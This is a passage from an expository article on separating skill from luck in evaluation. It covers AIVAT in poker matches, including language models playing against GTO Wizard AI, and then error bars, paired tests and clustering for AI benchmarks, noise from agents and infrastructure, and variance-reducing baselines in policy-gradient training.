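All the methods except raw winnings also require a value function, and how much noise they remove depends heavily on its quality. In Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game small enough to solve almost exactly, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when a near-perfect player faced itself. When the opponent raised and called at random, the values from self-play no longer fitted, and AIVAT removed 75%. The reduction fell to 69% when the calculation included the opponent's strategy, which should have helped, apparently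 because extra corrections based on poor values can add noise.

### Matches against people

DeepStack, a program that Schmid helped to build, played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players in 2016. Its raw winnings were 492 mbb a hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220. The AIVAT score was 486, with a margin of 40. Matching that margin with raw winnings would have required about 30 times as many hands, or 1.4 million. The reduction in hands was larger than in the self-play test, and Schmid attributes the difference to the quality of the values, which DeepStack computes as it plays.

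The raw result already showed that DeepStack was winning overall, so adjusting for luck mainly helped in judging its results against individual opponents. After adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven people who completed the full 3,000 hands, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

Correcting for luck changed the sign of the result for Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. Over 10,000 hands against five people at a time, Pluribus lost 70 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 88. After the AIVAT correction, it gained 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm write that this showed the program to be superhuman; Sandholm helped to build Pluribus. The adjusted score is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test but falls just short in a two-sided one. This evidence is decent but far weaker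 than DeepStack's. The raw loss doesn't contradict it, because that loss is less than one standard error from zero.

### Language models at the poker table

Language models have now had the same treatment. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an unbeatable strategy. The known strategy here is the program's, so the evaluator needs no information about how the model chooses its actions. Some of the results, converted to mbb a hand, were:

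| Player | Raw result | AIVAT score | Standard error of the AIVAT score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −263 | −160 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | +291 | −178 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +209 | −204 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −304 | −308 | 23 |
| Grok 4 (high reasoning) | −857 | −600 | 77 |
| A player that folds whenever it can | −631 | −646 | 17 |

Counting only chips won, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat GTO Wizard AI, one of the strongest poker programs in existence. Claude Opus 4.6's profit came from luck. Averaging over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held lowers the model's result from 209 to 56. Subtracting another 72 for lucky cards and 188 for the program's random choices, which happened to favor the model, leaves −204. Grok 4's score is not clearly better than that of folding every hand.

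GTO Wizard AI is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect its value function, but they can use the published figures to check for bias, since luck should roughly cancel over many players. Across the 19 players in the benchmark, the raw result is on average 17 mbb below the adjusted one, with a standard error of about 60 mbb, so there is no sign of bias. A typical gap for a single player is around 260 mbb, so the gaps for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are large but not extreme.

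Without AIVAT, this precision would be expensive. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours, so ten times as many would have cost about $19,000. However, the score doesn't penalize predictable play, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponent. Provost and colleagues think the models are predictable enough for a cleverer opponent to exploit.

With less noise, researchers can also test changes to a model's instructions. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models expert-written hints for each type of poker situation and scored them against the same program. GPT-5.5's loss fell from 132 ± 25 to 57 ± 21 mbb a hand, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 170 ± 28 to 87 ± 64. If these margins are standard errors, like those the paper quotes from the benchmark, the first improvement is 2.3 standard errors and the second only 1.2, so the hints may not have helped Claude Opus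 4.7.

### Fitting the values to the hands being scored

The proof that any value function gives an unbiased score assumes that the evaluator chooses the function without looking at the hands it will score. Kim and Sandholm show what can happen otherwise, using the published hands from the Pluribus match. They gave every position in the data its own adjustable value and tuned these values to make the scores vary as little as possible, the goal White and Bowling had proposed for training.

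All 14 players, Pluribus and the 13 people, then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb a hand, with standard errors between 25 and 113. Poker players consider 100 mbb a hand an immense win rate. The players also could not all have won, because whatever one player wins, the others lose.

In the gamble, suppose the evaluator can choose a different value of a win for each try, after seeing how the try went. For a try that won, the evaluator sets the value to 3.33, and the adjusted result is 5 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 2. For a try that lost, the evaluator sets it to 20, and the adjusted result is 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2. Every try now scores 2, with no variance, although the true mean is 0.5. Other choices would make every try score 7 or −3. The correction no longer averages zero, because the value of a win depends on whether the player won.

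In a second experiment, Kim and Sandholm tuned the values to push each player's result as far as possible from zero, first in one direction and then in the other. After ten rounds of tuning, they could "prove" for each of the 14 players both that the player was winning and that the player was losing. The least impressive of these proofs had a p-value below 10⁻⁶². (A p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the claim were false.)

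Their remedy is to fix the value function before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. White and Bowling had also kept their training hands separate from their test hands. But a reader of a luck-adjusted score usually can't tell whether the values were chosen before the evaluation data was seen. A very small standard error doesn't show that they were, since values fitted to the evaluation data also produced very small errors. It would help if evaluators published the value function before the match and the raw results after it.

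### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Even a value function fixed in advance is more reliable for some positions than for others. Kim and Sandholm's second proposal therefore gives less weight to hands whose corrections are more uncertain. They train a model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its values, calculate the resulting uncertainty in each hand's adjusted score, and average the scores, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

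They tested this on the Pluribus data. They didn't have Pluribus's strategy, so they could correct only for the cards, as in MIVAT. The raw winnings had a standard error of 88 mbb. The corrections were so poor that applying them with equal weights raised it to 99, while weighting them by this method lowered it to 75. They report a 43.0% reduction in the number of hands needed, but that is relative to the equally weighted corrections. Compared with the raw winnings, the reduction is about 27%.

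Weighting can also introduce bias. In the coin-toss policy, suppose the evaluator weights scores by its confidence, giving the safe action a weight of 4 and the gamble a weight of 1. After a perfect correction for the draw, the two actions score 1 and 0.5, so the weighted average converges to (4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.9, but the policy's true value is 0.75. In general, the bias in a large sample is the covariance between weight and score, divided by the average weight.

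Kim and Sandholm estimate this bias at 3 mbb for their main model, small compared with the 24 mbb cut in the standard error. They also argue that the model's assumptions make the weights and the scores uncorrelated, so that the method is unbiased. They make the same argument for two simpler models, but for those, weighting moved Pluribus's result from −80 to 0, and they estimate the bias at 80, more than the standard error of 74. The weighted score was therefore unreliable for two of the three models they tried. They argue more convincingly that a player could hardly exploit the weights, because doing so would require predicting where the evaluator's model has high uncertainty.

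### When nobody knows the odds

Wrong odds bias the mean score, even though wrong values don't. Suppose the evaluator again values a win at 4 but puts the gamble's chance of winning at three in ten. Its average estimate before the draw is then 1.2, so a win scores 5 − 2.8 = 2.2 and a loss scores 1.2. The mean score is 1.3, which makes the gamble look better than the safe action. Neither more tries nor a better estimate of the payoff from a win will correct this.

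The problem doesn't arise in card games, because the rules fix the odds and a log records every card. Most real tasks have no such rules or log. Nobody can list the replies a customer might have given to a support agent, or say how likely each one was. A web search returns different pages on different days for reasons no one records. A forecaster's task is to estimate the odds themselves, so an evaluator who used the market's price as the true probability would carry any error in that price into the score.

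The method of Zinkevich and colleagues requires the odds only for the events it corrects, and they mention a robot whose behaviour is known but whose environment is not. A company testing its own language model is in a similar position, because it can read off the probability of every token the model writes. It would still need a value function that estimates how much each choice of words changes the chance of success, and a poor one would remove little noise. If the testers randomise part of a simulated task, such as which of several faults a program contains, they know those odds too and can correct for them.

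The players' strategies should also stay fixed during a match. If a player improves partway through, each hand's score is still an unbiased estimate of that player's performance at the time, but the average mixes performance before and after the change. The value function also becomes outdated, since it reflects the play of whoever produced the training hands. Neither problem arises in a match between programs that no longer change, and the evaluator can reuse the same values for every hand.

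## Chance in benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers compare models. Nobody knows the odds behind the choice of its questions, so evaluators can't subtract luck from a score as they do in poker. They can still estimate how large the luck is likely to be and report the estimate as an error bar. Chance in the questions, responses and training run affects a score, and so does the computer setup that runs the test. Most error bars cover only one or two of these four sources of variation.

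### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the standard deviation that a score would have over many repetitions of the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar ones. If a model answers each of n independent questions once and gets a share p of them right, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

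A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.02, or about 2 points. A score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 9 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 66% to 74% for the first score and from 32% to 68% for the second.

Many well-known benchmarks are small. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page. The table gives the figures for a model that gets half the questions right.

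| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME, one year | Competition mathematics | 30 | 9.1 | ±17.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a computer terminal | 66 | 6.2 | ±12.1 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 164 | 3.9 | ±7.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 3.6 | ±7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |

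### Which question an error bar answers

| Source of chance | How to observe it | Question that its error bar answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of questions | Write new questions of the same kind | Would the model do as well on other questions? |
| Sampling of responses | Run the model again on the same questions | Would the model get this score again on this test? |
| Training seed | Train again with other random numbers | Would the training method produce an equally good model again? |
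| Test environment | Change the hardware, time limits or tools | Would another laboratory get the same score? |

If the first three sources are independent, their variances add. With n questions, K responses to each and R separately trained models, the variance of the average score is roughly

question variance/n + response variance/(nK) + training variance/R

The formula p(1 − p)/n covers the first two terms together when the model answers each question once, but it leaves out training variance. A company choosing between two finished models can ignore that variance because it will use those same models, but a researcher who claims that one training method beats another must account for it.

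### Several responses to each question

Suppose a model's success rates on the individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Miller calculates that the question variance is then 1/12 and the response variance 1/6. On a test of 500 questions, this gives the following standard errors:

| Responses per question | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
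| Unlimited | 1.3 |

Sampling more responses to each question can remove at most two thirds of the variance here, and only adding questions will reduce the rest. An evaluator who collects ten responses to each question and treats all 5,000 as independent will report a standard error of 0.7 points, half the correct figure.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) draws 32 responses to every question, including the 30 in each AIME test. Under Miller's assumption, drawing 32 responses instead of one would cut the standard error of an AIME score from 9.1 points to 5.4.

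Some evaluators instead lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against it. At temperature zero, a model will always be right on a true-or-false question it used to answer correctly 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to answer correctly 40% of the time. In his example, this removes the response variance but triples the question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. The average score can also shift. Wang found much the same trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Most of the noise came from the responses at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

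When the whole answer is one token, as in a multiple-choice test without written reasoning, a better method is to use the probability that the model assigns to the right option as the score. This eliminates response noise.

Wang also shows that the usual way to measure response noise wastes data. Evaluators often run a test five times and take the standard deviation of the five totals. Computing the variance within each question and averaging over the questions estimates the same quantity more precisely. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second.

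### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 300 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 100 |

System A scores 72% and system B scores 68% on a benchmark of 500 questions. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.72 × 0.28/500 + 0.68 × 0.32/500), or 2.9 points, so A's lead of 4 points is only 1.4 standard errors.

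A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, which is +1, 0 or −1. These differences have a variance of 100/500 − 0.04² = 0.198, so their average has a standard error of √(0.198/500), or 2.0 points. The same 4-point lead is now 2.0 standard errors, just enough for significance at the 5% level. Pairing helps here, as it does in duplicate bridge, because a hard question lowers both scores and its difficulty mostly cancels.

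Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the paired standard error with one response per question is usually close to that of a single model's score, as in this example. Most of the noise left after pairing is response noise, so pairing and repetition work best together. For two typical models near 50% on HumanEval, the smallest significant difference is 11 points with neither technique, 8 points with one, and 2 to 4 points with both. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model during training) raised this to 3.5.

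Paired tests need each model's result on every question, which a leaderboard with one total per model doesn't provide. Wang asks benchmark maintainers to publish these results. Gkountouras and colleagues used per-question results to compute uncertainty with the paired bootstrap, a common method. They made 10,000 sets of questions by drawing at random from the test, with replacement, and recalculated the difference between the models on each set.

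Before running a test, an evaluator can also calculate how many questions it needs. In Miller's example, detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes 969 questions, even with no response noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. If each model instead gives one response per question, with a response variance of 1/6, the number rises to about 3,900. On a test with 198 questions, raising the number of responses from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5, which is still larger than most of the gaps between closely ranked models on leaderboards.

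### Questions that belong together

The formulas above assume that the questions are independent. In MGSM, a mathematics test, the same 250 problems appear in ten languages. If a model always solved a problem in every language or in none, its 2,500 answers would contain only as much information as 250 answers, and the true standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times the one the formulas give.

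Real tests lie between independence and that extreme. To compute a clustered standard error, Miller takes each pair of answers within a group, multiplies their deviations from the average score, and adds these products to the variance. For Anthropic's models, this raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

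The same applies to rephrased versions of a question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct values would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Intervals for small tests

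When a model gets all 20 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model's true accuracy may be below 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, attribute such failures to reliance on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few results. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

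They recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score reasonably unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for 20 right answers out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. For 15 out of 30, it runs from 33% to 67%, which is close to the usual normal-approximation interval, so the choice of formula matters most for scores near 0% and 100%.

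Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. Its lower limit for the perfect score is also 84%. In their simulations of small tests with clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage. Bayesian methods have an advantage in the main simulations, which draw the true accuracies from the distribution the methods assume. But they also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

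A benchmark can also have enough tasks overall but too few of the kind that matters most. METR, a research organisation, reports a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need. METR estimates the time horizon from a curve of success against task length. For a strong model, the estimate depends mainly on the few longest tasks, and the intervals around it are wide.

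Suppose a model completes three of the six longest tasks, which take people around 8 hours. The Wilson interval for its success rate is 19% to 81%. If success falls by 10 points each time the task length doubles, an error of 30 points shifts the horizon by three doublings, so those six results are compatible with a horizon anywhere from 1 to 64 hours. Results on shorter tasks help to rule out the low end. If a model completes all six, setting an upper limit on its horizon requires longer tasks, not more runs of the same ones.

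### Training runs and checkpoints

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models of different quality, because random numbers set the initial weights and the order of the data. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to measure this variation with little compute. They trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, each with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single model, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Developers can therefore estimate a benchmark's training noise from one run. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, scores ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of a run.

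Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its last checkpoints, and its signal as the largest difference in score between any two of the models being compared. They divide both by the mean score. Developers often train small models on several datasets and use the best dataset for a large model. To test whether the ratio of signal to noise predicts a benchmark's usefulness for this choice, Heineman and colleagues took 25 datasets and checked how often small models ranked a pair of them in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Across benchmarks, the ratio explained 63% of the variation in this agreement, while neither signal nor noise predicted it alone.

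A smaller benchmark can rank datasets more reliably than a larger one. Cutting MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to the 16 subjects with the best ratios raised agreement by 2.6 points. However, subjects with high ratios are those that separate these models well, and they may not be the subjects users care about.

Changing the metric made a bigger difference. Small models solve almost none of the problems in Minerva MATH, so their accuracy is nearly all noise. Their accuracy predicted the order of the larger models only 51% of the time, which is about chance. Heineman and colleagues raised this to 90% by replacing accuracy with the probability that the model assigns to the text of the correct answer, adjusted for length. This metric doesn't test whether a model can find the answer itself, so it is better suited to decisions during development than to a published score.

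Training noise can also be larger than the margin of error from the choice of test questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek, then repeated the training twice, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. On 1,000 test questions, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The margin of error from the choice of questions alone was ±3.4 points. Generating the responses added little noise, because the models always chose their most likely next token. Much of the second model's drop came from logic questions, where it had shifted from answering "true" to "unknown".

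Before this check, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes, all of them smaller than the gap between seeds. They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. These numbers are rough, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation and are too few to show whether such a collapse happens in one run out of three or one out of twenty.

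To separate training noise from response noise, researchers can train several models and evaluate each one several times. The spread between the models' averages contains both kinds of noise, while the spread within each model comes from its responses and can be subtracted. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) averages most of its results over three training seeds and reports the two spreads separately. Training noise varies by benchmark. Wang found that pairs of seeds differed significantly more often than question and response noise would predict on Natural Questions, a knowledge test, but less often on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

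### Agents and their environment

An agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, so a small early difference can change everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Some of their results were:

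| Model and agent program | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Lowest and highest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8–32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2–21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4–26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8–25.2% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8–65.0% |

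In theory, a temperature of zero makes every run identical, but rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. Setting the temperature to zero also cut DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points, a clear example of the shift that Miller warns about. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run put its repair in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

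Rerunning an agent on the same tasks does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0, the standard error of a single run is √(0.314 × 0.686/500), or 2.1 points. The standard deviation between runs is 1.0, so the choice of tasks must account for √(2.1² − 1.0²), or about 1.8 points. Averaging ten runs would lower the total standard error only from 2.1 to about 1.9. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a typical comparison needs 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, but these run counts apply only to performance on these 500 tasks.

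Variation between runs matters to anyone who has to rely on an agent. With the R2E-Gym program, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. On one office-software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 between runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

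The computer that runs the test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

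Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut the share of tasks that crashed from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score didn't change significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Raising resources further increased the score by almost 4 points, while crashes fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The extra memory let the model use approaches that were otherwise impossible, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

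Such a difference is a bias, so repeating the test on the same machine won't remove it. Generous limits also change what the test measures, by favouring models that use a lot of memory over models that write lean programs. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. Some environmental effects vary randomly, such as server speed at different times of day, and testing on several days would average these out. Anthropic noticed such an effect but didn't measure it.

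Benchmark organisers have started to make scores more comparable. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent program, because the program can change the score. With 66 tasks, however, the standard error from the choice of tasks is still about 6 points near a score of 50%.

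### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test with k options, a model that knows nothing will still get about 1/k of the questions right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest blindly. Its expected score is p = s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, correcting for guessing turns a score of 70% into (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60%, and a score of 25% into zero. Exams with k options per question that subtract 1/(k − 1) of a point for every wrong answer give the same result if nobody leaves a question blank.

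The correction removes the average benefit of guessing, but not the luck of the individual guesses. Dividing by 0.75 also increases the standard error, from 2.0 to 2.7 points for a score of 70% on 500 questions. Because the correction rescales two models' scores by the same factor, it doesn't change their order or the significance of the difference. It therefore matters for claims such as "the model knows 60% of this material", but not for rankings on a single test.

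The formula also assumes that guesses are blind. A model that can rule out two of four options gets half its guesses right, and the formula counts some of those as knowledge. A similar problem affects Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek logic questions, which have three possible answers, because one of the answers is correct 67% of the time. A model that always gives that answer scores 67%, and the formula counts this as knowing about half the material. Kirouane and Petrocheilos instead group the questions by correct answer, compute the share the model gets right in each group, and average the three shares. The same model then scores 33%, the level expected from blind guessing.

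Once models solve some of a benchmark's tasks some of the time, the ordinary standard errors apply, however hard the tasks are. Tasks that can't be solved by guessing can seem to need fewer questions because, as Wang notes, no one would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem in mathematics.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

Suppose the answer key for a 500-question benchmark has 25 wrong answers. A model that always gives the true answer then scores 95%, with an interval from 93% to 97%, which excludes its real accuracy of 100%. A model that had memorised the key would score 100%, and a paired test would put it ahead of the perfect model by more than five standard errors. All the formulas in this section assume that the recorded marks are correct, so they can't detect errors in the key.

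Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low signal-to-noise ratio might identify faulty questions. Other researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Since MMLU has 57 subjects, about seven would overlap by chance, so this is only weak evidence, and someone still has to check the answers.

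If a benchmark's questions leaked into a model's training data, they are no longer a random sample of questions like them, because the model was trained on these and not the others. A model that has memorised 10% of the questions and can solve 60% of the rest will score about 64%. With 500 questions, the true figure of 60% lies within the 95% interval. With 5,000, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and the interval excludes 60%. Pairing doesn't help if only one of the two models was trained on the questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that leaks which standard checks miss had inflated accuracy on their translated benchmark. Newly written questions of the same kind are a more direct test for leaks, because a model that relied on memory should do worse on them.

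## Reducing luck in the training signal

A training algorithm turns every reward into a change in the policy, so a lucky reward makes the system more likely to repeat whatever it happened to do. Training can reduce this luck by subtracting a control variate, as in poker. Researchers call this control variate a baseline. Even a poor baseline leaves the average update correct, as long as it doesn't depend on the action being evaluated.

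### The policy gradient

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change a policy's parameters so that its expected reward, J, rises fastest. For a task with a single action a and reward r,

∇J = E[r × ∇ log π(a)]

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction that makes the action more likely. The algorithm samples an action, observes the reward, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. For a language model, the action can be a whole response, and log π is then a sum over its tokens. The sum includes only what the policy wrote. *FutureWorld*, for example, leaves out the text that the search tool returns.

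Suppose a policy chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 5, and a single parameter θ sets its probability of gambling, q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The term ∇ log π is then 1 − q for the gamble and −q for the safe action. For a policy that gambles half the time, these are +0.5 and −0.5. The gamble's expected reward is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.125. It is negative because the gamble pays less on average than the safe action, so the policy should gamble less.

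### Why a baseline adds no bias

With a baseline b, the update becomes (r − b) × ∇ log π(a). The average effect of the subtracted part is

E[b ∇ log π(a)] = b Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇(Σ π(a)) = 0

The first step takes b outside the sum over actions, which is allowed only if b is the same for every action. The second step holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π/π. The last step holds because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

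The gamble shows the effect of using the policy's value, 0.75, as the baseline.

| Episode | Probability | Update without baseline | Update with baseline 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe action | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Gamble, won | 0.05 | +2.5 | +2.125 |
| Gamble, lost | 0.45 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Mean | | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Variance | | 0.42 | 0.28 |

A baseline lets the system learn from lost gambles, each of which then makes gambling less likely. It also reduces the variance of the updates by a third, so the system needs about 72 episodes instead of 108 before the average update is two standard errors from zero.

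All the remaining variance comes from the draw. In Pan and Schölkopf's identity, the return minus the value equals skill plus luck, and this baseline does not remove the luck. If the updates used the true advantages, +0.25 and −0.25, every update would equal −0.125.

The value isn't always the best baseline. For a policy that gambles nine times in ten, using the value of 0.55 as the baseline leaves a variance of 0.035, while a baseline of 0.95 leaves 0.020. The best baseline lies close to the reward of the rare safe action because ∇ log π is much larger in magnitude for that action (−0.9, against +0.1 for the gamble). In a large network, finding the best baseline requires the size of ∇ log π for each response. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, note that this typically takes a lot of computation, so most methods approximate the value instead.

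### Three ways to estimate the value

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long a standard algorithm for training language models, uses a second network to learn the value by predicting the reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The baseline can therefore change partway through a response, but the second network is another large model to train and tune.

The other two methods avoid this by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing them. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) judges each response against the average reward of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

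advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

Suppose one of eight responses is right.

| Method | Advantage of the right response | Advantage of each wrong response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| Group mean only | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Including a response's own reward in the average shrinks each update slightly but doesn't change its direction, even though it seems to break the rule that a baseline mustn't depend on the action. In a group of G responses, the reward minus the group mean is exactly (1 − 1/G) times the leave-one-out advantage. With eight responses, every update is seven eighths of its proper size, and a slightly higher learning rate corrects for this.

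### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the training objective as well as the size of the updates. For a question that the model solves with probability p, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is √(p(1 − p)), so in large groups the division multiplies the question's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), training then maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p. Under this objective, an improvement from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%, and so does an improvement from 98% to 99%.

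This matters little if the model can improve on every question at once, since both objectives are highest when it solves everything. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small test with a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. A variant without the division or GRPO's adjustment for response length reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, while the standard version reached 52.6%. The gap is no larger than the difference between seeds, so the test doesn't show which version is better.

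These comparisons also have to allow for the change in step size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when one response in the group is right, dropping the division shrinks the advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of 8 and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. A variant that seems slower may just need a higher learning rate. But the division does serious harm when the model is forecasting chance events.

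### Borrowing from other questions

The average of a few responses is a noisy estimate of the value. With four responses per question, the leave-one-out baseline rests on three rewards, and it will be 0 for many questions that the model sometimes solves. Zeng and colleagues reduce this noise by moving each baseline towards the average of the other questions in the batch:

b = (1 − λ) × (mean of the other responses) + λ × (mean of the other questions)

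For a batch of n questions with m responses each, they prove that the best weight is

λ = (n − 1)/n × v/(v + s)

where s is the variance of the true success rates between questions, and v is the average variance of a single reward within a question, divided by m − 1. The baseline therefore relies more on other questions when there are few responses, or when the questions are about equally hard. This is a form of shrinkage, a statistical technique for estimating many averages at once. It accepts some bias in each estimate in return for a smaller total error.

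In Miller's example of evenly spread success rates, s is 1/12 and the variance of a single reward is 1/6 on average. In a large batch, this gives:

| Responses per question | Best λ | Average squared advantage, leave-one-out | Average squared advantage, shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.178 | 0.176 |

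The average squared advantage is a rough guide to the noise in the update. It can't fall below 0.167, the variance that would remain if the true success rates were known. Shrinkage therefore helps most with two to four responses and hardly at all with sixteen.

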